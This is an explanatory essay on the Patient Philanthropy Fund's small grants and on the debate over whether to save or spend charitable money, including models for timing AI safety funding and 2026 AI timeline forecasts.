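The fund makes one small grant a year until it finds a reason to spend heavily. Its known grants by late November 2026 were:

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group | $2,000 | An analysis of funding for nuclear security |
| 2023 | Emerging Challenges Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy | $2,000 | Work to reduce existential and catastrophic risks |
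| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $2,600 | British policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology |
| 2025 | METR | $5,393 | Tests of how well AI systems work on their own, and of how long a task they can complete |

The total is $11,993, or less than 0.4% of what the fund held in November 2026. That month, the page listed no grant for 2026, although the previous three had come in August or September. This is weak evidence that the committee skipped a year, because the list also omits the 2022 grant.

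Founders Pledge caps these grants at 1% of the fund, and the committee has stayed well below that. The 2024 grant was about 0.1% of the balance. Under the spending rule from Trammell's work, a single funder with a discount rate of 0.2% and η = 1 would have spent twice that share.

The grants are small because they are mainly practice. They give the committee experience before it has to spend a large sum, show donors how it makes decisions, and give it a reason to keep its list of research partners up to date. Founders Pledge also hopes the grants will attract other donors and help it learn about patient giving.

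The 2022 grant, for example, came about because the MacArthur Foundation, a major supporter of work on nuclear security, was leaving the field. The fund exists partly to respond when a large funder leaves an important cause, so the committee asked Founders Pledge's researchers to look for opportunities. They interviewed experts, including current and former grantmakers at large foundations, and estimated a shortfall of more than $7 million. According to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, the researchers concluded that giving $2,000 to an organisation working on nuclear risk would be mostly symbolic.

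They instead recommended a $2,000 grant for an article of up to 2,000 words by Alex Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, on what MacArthur's exit meant. Founders Pledge accepted that the article might have no effect, but thought there was a small chance it would help other funders direct far larger sums. The committee consulted one more expert and approved the grant. The research very likely cost more than the grant, so it makes sense only as practice in making grants.

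Toma wrote more than 4,500 words. She estimated the shortfall at about $5 million a year after 2023 if no other major funder arrived, and argued that replacing MacArthur's money would not be enough because philanthropists had neglected the field for so long. She also thought MacArthur's exit might do some good, because funders had kept a few organisations on "philanthropic life support" for years out of habit, ego or friendship.

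Founders Pledge drew several lessons for patient donors. A public database of nuclear grants had made the shortfall easy to estimate, and similar databases for AI safety and biosecurity would help a fund notice when funding was declining. Founders Pledge also came to see a funding crisis as a chance to change a field. Groups that have just lost their main supporter may accept new conditions, so a donor who rescued biosecurity research, for example, could require checks on publishing dangerous findings. In hindsight, Founders Pledge would have asked for more numbers, such as a forecast of the chance that another funder would commit at least $5 million a year.

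This episode was the first case that closely matched the fund's purpose, but it was too big for the fund. The fund held about $2 million in 2022, enough to cover Toma's shortfall for less than five months. The 2026 balance would cover about eight months. The committee never took a firm view on whether donors concerned with the long-term future should fill the gap, so the fund's size may not have decided the matter.

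Founders Pledge has described only in general terms what would justify a large grant. In an interview with Vox around the launch, Trammell spoke of "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". The 2024 review reports that no outsized need or opportunity had yet required one, but doesn't explain how large an opportunity would have to be. The committee has to judge that. A numerical threshold might be false precision, but without one, donors can't easily tell whether the committee is waiting for a good opportunity or just putting off spending.

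Soon after the launch, Rojc (2021) raised a more basic doubt in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace “Patient Philanthropy”*. To him, a new pool of $1 million, or even $100 million, seemed superfluous because wealthy people already had trillions of dollars waiting in investment portfolios, foundations and donor-advised funds. He thought emergencies such as COVID-19 showed a shortage of will rather than money. He suggested that the fund choose one threat and, while it waited to spend, develop the expertise and people to deal with it.

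Bouchard likewise argues that donors can hold their own reserves and that working foundations can redirect their spending in a crisis. A commenter named Jason replied that if large foundations tend to grow slow and bloated, they are unlikely to respond quickly, and that money in a donor's own account is not committed to charity. As his reply suggests, the Patient Philanthropy Fund adds a binding purpose and a committee whose job is to watch for the right moment. But Rojc is right about the amount. At its current size, the fund could pay for a study or keep a small organisation open, but in most emergencies it would need much richer donors to follow its lead.

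## The dispute over waiting while AI advances, 2019 to 2026

If the greatest danger to humanity comes within ten years, money the fund still has in the stock market at that point may do no good. Philosophers and donors were arguing about this before the fund existed, and progress in AI has made the argument more urgent.

### How special is this century?

The hinge of history is the time when resources can most influence the long-term future. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) gave several reasons to doubt that it is now. He defined the more influential of two times as the one to which a longtermist would rather send extra resources, if the recipient had to use them on direct work rather than invest them. On this definition, a time is influential only if the people alive then know enough to use the resources well.

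MacAskill's main argument starts from a low prior, the probability a person should assign before looking at the evidence. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which is enough to make its expected future at least a million centuries long. If every century is equally likely to be the hinge, the chance that it is this one is 1 in a million. People in earlier centuries can affect more future people, so he also tried counting only the first tenth of the centuries, which raises the chance to 1 in 100,000.

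Raising the probability that this century is the hinge from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times as likely if it is the hinge as if it isn't. MacAskill thought the evidence was much weaker than that. People who lived through the Reformation or the world wars could also have believed that everything depended on their time. If even one century in a hundred looks like the hinge to the people living in it, that appearance raises the odds by a factor of at most 100, to 1 in 1,000. His own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called it "very made-up and very unstable".

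Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied that the conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was wrong. An early extinction rules out a later one, so the chance that a given century brings the decisive event should be lower the further off that century is. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is roughly 1 in 2,000. But Ord preferred to measure time in human lives. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, so he put the chance for the coming century at about 5%, or 2.5% under a slightly different version of the rule. Applying MacAskill's factor of 100 to a prior of 5% gives 84%.

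MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under it, the first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that prevent their own repetition, and that MacAskill's method implied almost no chance of extinction in the next century, whatever the evidence. Ord admitted that his rule also has a problem, because in its simplest form it gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of having come this far without a decisive event.

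Ord and MacAskill were estimating partly different things. Ord's figure is the chance of a decisive event, while MacAskill's is the chance that money does more good now than at any other time. Ord's estimate is more relevant in practice to a fund that has already raised its money, because a decisive event can make savings useless even if money would have done more good in 1960.

MacAskill also argued that people today should pass money on to successors who will know more. He would rather a longtermist in 1600 had saved money for the present than tried to shape the far future directly, since nobody then had the concept of expected value, let alone of AI risk. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credited as an influence on the essay, replied that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had discussed advanced AI decades ago, and that people feared engineered plagues early in the twentieth century.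 He argued that a donor at that time could have founded whole fields of research, and that each dollar would have achieved much more than it does in a crowded field. MacAskill conceded that his claim about the ignorance of earlier decades was too strong and "probably just wrong".

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, later criticised both arguments and MacAskill's definition of influence. MacAskill came to trust detailed reasoning about particular technologies more. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned this way had judged COVID-19, solar power and AI progress well. That weakens his 2019 case, which relied partly on people's poor record of judging how much new technologies matter.

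### What a deadline costs

A nearby danger can be modelled as a yearly chance h that a decisive period begins, with saved money useless once it begins. A dollar saved for t years is then useful with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, so h adds to the discount rate, as a risk of expropriation would. Under the spending rule from Trammell's work, with η = 1, the share to spend each year rises by the same amount. The table assumes a donor who otherwise discounts at 0.2% a year and earns 5%, and its third column accounts only for h.

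| Yearly chance h | Chance that money is still useful after 20 years | Average useful value of $1,000 after 20 years | Share to spend each year | Yearly spending from $3.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $2,653 | 0.2% | $6,500 |
| 1% | 82% | $2,170 | 1.2% | $39,000 |
| 10% | 12% | $323 | 10.2% | $331,500 |

Investment growth easily makes up for the danger at 1%, but at 10% each year of waiting loses more than it earns. The break-even point is a little under 5%. Even in the middle row, the recommended annual spending is more than three times the total of the fund's known grants since its launch.

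The calculation is different for a grant that permanently lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose the risk is 1% a year and a grant today would lower it to 0.9%. A donor who instead invests the money for twenty years at 5% a year has 2.65 times as much, which might buy a cut 2.65 times as large. If the risk lasts a century, giving now raises humanity's chance of survival by 3.9 percentage points and waiting raises it by 8.7. If the risk lasts only 25 years, giving now adds 2.0 points and waiting adds 1.0, because the larger cut applies for only five years. The donor therefore has to estimate how long the risk will last as well as how great it is.

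### A model for AI safety spending

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a fuller model of the problem. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion, and spends it on safety research and on influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% a year after ten years. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly with preparation at first, then quickly, then levels off.

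The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030 depend on the median date for AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI safe:

| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | under 10% | under 10% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year and concluded that they should together spend at least 5%. When safety is hard and AGI is distant, the funder saves more to reach the steep part of the curve later. Timing also matters less in that case. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improves the result by 39% if safety is of medium difficulty and AGI comes around 2030, but by less than 2% if safety is hard and AGI comes around 2050.

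These rates depend heavily on the inputs. In an earlier model, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best policy was to invest everything while AGI was very unlikely within the decade and to spend about 3% a year near its median date. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reported that the model's best rate was no higher than 5% even with an aggressive timeline. One reader in the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought Cook and Corlouer's 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes was far too high, and a lower figure would favour more saving. Cook and Corlouer also acknowledge that they model exogenous learning poorly, and the large advantage for waiting in the Founders Pledge study depended on such learning.

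A spending target for all funders together does not require each one to spend at that rate. The Patient Philanthropy Fund holds less than a thousandth of the $4 billion in the model, so it could keep saving while others spend. But Cook and Corlouer believed the others were spending too slowly. If they were right, an extra dollar would do more good in a grant than in the fund.

### Keeping money for the emergency

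The deadline argument assumes that saved money is useless once the decisive period begins. Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend its remaining money quickly. Spending a tenth of the money over six months improved the result by 36% compared with having no alarm, and spending a fifth over a year improved it by 56%. The alarm makes reserves more valuable, but in this model it also raised the best rate of spending before the warning.

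Founders Pledge used a similar idea to compare the fund with its new Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which makes grants continually. *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* describes two invented donors, Alex and Bo. Alex expects transformative AI soon, built with today's machine learning, and thinks current safety research is promising, so Alex puts 20% in the Patient Philanthropy Fund and 80% in the other. Bo expects powerful AI to be so different from today's systems that current safety work may be of little use. Bo also thinks it could arrive suddenly, leaving very little time for safety work, which might then need enormous sums. Bo therefore puts 80% in the Patient Philanthropy Fund as a kind of insurance.

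Later events have supported only part of Bo's view. The AI systems that were doing research by 2026 came from the same line of machine learning as those of 2022, which favours Alex. Bo's worry about a sudden need looks stronger, but as insurance the fund is far too small for the crisis Founders Pledge imagined, which required hundreds of millions of dollars at once, around a hundred times what the fund holds.

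Reserves can also protect a cause against the loss of its other donors. Shulman made this point in 2019, adding that losing donors was a better reason to save than nuclear war, which would probably destroy the savings too. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, bringing down a foundation that Cook and Corlouer had described weeks earlier as crucial to AI safety. In an EA Forum discussion in December 2025, one participant wrote that Trammell's advice had aged very well, because much of the FTX money might have been saved if people had followed it.

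Saving could have preserved money that FTX had already handed over, but not money that it had only promised. Even some of the money handed over might have been lost, because creditors of a bankrupt company can often recover its recent gifts. FTX's collapse also tested the fund, since Trammell had named a fall in funding as a reason to spend. The fund's only known grant in the following year was its usual small one.

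### The exchanges of December 2025

Bouchard made two arguments against waiting in the same month, both about global poverty. In the first, a donor gives $10 billion to poor people through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. If the recipients invest it at 7% a year, they have $8.68 trillion after a century, the same amount the donor could have given them by investing the money and waiting. If they would rather spend it at once, Bouchard sees no reason to overrule them.

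The other argument compares lives saved. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion saves about 1.82 million people today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million in 2126, and the $8.68 trillion would save only 1.16 million. As Bouchard says, the comparison depends on how far those countries catch up. Waiting would save more lives if the cost of saving a life in 2126 were below about $4.8 million.

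Trammell replied that recipients are as impatient as other people and tend to save too little. He wanted donors to do "what's best for people and their descendants", which can mean being more patient than the recipients would choose to be. His theory implies only that giving would probably do more good at some later time, not that a hundred years is the right wait. When Bouchard asked whether the Against Malaria Foundation should stop buying bednets and put its money in an index fund, Trammell said no. His claim was about extra spending, and he did not think the best total to spend today was zero.

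He gave the example of a country that would otherwise stay poor for another 200 years. Spending $1 million now has a 1% chance of starting rapid growth, while investing it for a century and then spending it has a 4% chance. If growth adds one unit of welfare a year, giving now yields an average of 1% × 200 = 2 units, and waiting yields 4% × 100 = 4. Giving now is better if the country would have started growing on its own after a century, because the later gift would then add nothing.

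Both sides' calculations concern global poverty, so they don't apply directly to a fund for reducing existential risk. Donors can't give money early to people who don't yet exist and let them choose when to spend it, and the cost of preventing extinction doesn't necessarily rise with incomes in poor countries. Bouchard's objection about power does apply to the fund. Patient philanthropy works best when investments grow faster than the economy, a condition that the economist Thomas Piketty blames for rising inequality. Bouchard guesses that foundations that let their investments compound for long enough would almost certainly contribute to plutocracy or authoritarian rule.

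Shulman had suggested in 2019 that governments would probably step in first, since a foundation with half the world's wealth could expect new taxes. The prospect of intervention eases the worry about power but makes very long compounding less attractive to donors. Bouchard would rather see donors invest for themselves, and would be furious to find that a charity was holding donations unspent. The Patient Philanthropy Fund at least tells donors plainly that it will wait to spend their money.

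Bouchard also asked what the case for waiting assumes about transformative AI, which could end poverty or make a foundation's plans obsolete. Trammell pointed to a longer paper in which he had tried to weigh these possibilities. He thought they probably did not outweigh his central point about impatience, "but they might".

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In 2026 MacAskill argued for saving again, this time on the assumption that transformative AI may be close. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, not before it. This would be a burst of very fast progress that begins when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Investments might grow 10-fold to 100-fold, and AI workers could remove the shortage of skilled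 staff that limits charities today. A donor could then put many AI researchers to work on pandemic defences or on understanding AI systems.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N, writing for the funding platform Manifund, argues for 30% to 50%. Manifund distributes donations and so has an interest in faster giving, but its main objection to waiting is strong. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow too. In Carol N's illustration, $1 billion might be half of a year's giving now, but if it grew tenfold while yearly giving reached $1 trillion, it would be 1%.

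In Trammell's model, the patient funder gains because impatient funders run out of money. If other donors are about to become much richer, the reverse is true, and early dollars are the scarce ones. New organisations also need years to learn their work and earn trust, and money cannot always speed this up. MacAskill shares some of this worry, and says his argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on slow, real-world learning.

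The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argued that by the time the savings were ready, either people would be dead or have lost control, or things would be going well and money would be plentiful. Carol N traced part of the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some possible futures are still far better than others, so money could do a great deal after the danger of extinction has passed. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has less reason to wait.

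This argument gives the Patient Philanthropy Fund limited support. Its global index fund would capture only part of a boom in AI shares, and MacAskill and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. They also mean waiting until the intelligence explosion, which could be a few years away, rather than for a century or two.

### The view from late 2026

Some forecasts are still compatible with a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record, said 2047. A constant yearly chance of about 2.8% would reach a cumulative 50% by 2050, and one of about 3.2% would do so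 by 2047. If such AI marked the end of useful giving, h would be around 3%. Waiting would still be slightly better than giving now at a 5% return, but the donor in the earlier table should spend about 3.2% a year, or $104,000 from a fund of this size. For someone whose median date is 2030, h would be about 16%, and waiting would be much worse than giving now.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests less time. The forecasters answered in April and May, before Anthropic published a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. In it, the company estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers work under human supervision, so it does not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. But such a steep rise in six months is hard to reconcile with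 a steady 3% yearly risk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If governments or companies acted on the call, h would fall and patient donors would have more time. But campaigning for laws to slow AI may be an unusually good use of money now, since donations made after the vote cannot affect it. Amodei's November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes a pause of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The fund's 2025 grant to METR supported tests that could help its committee anticipate that point, but three months is very little time for a committee that has so far made about one small grant a year.
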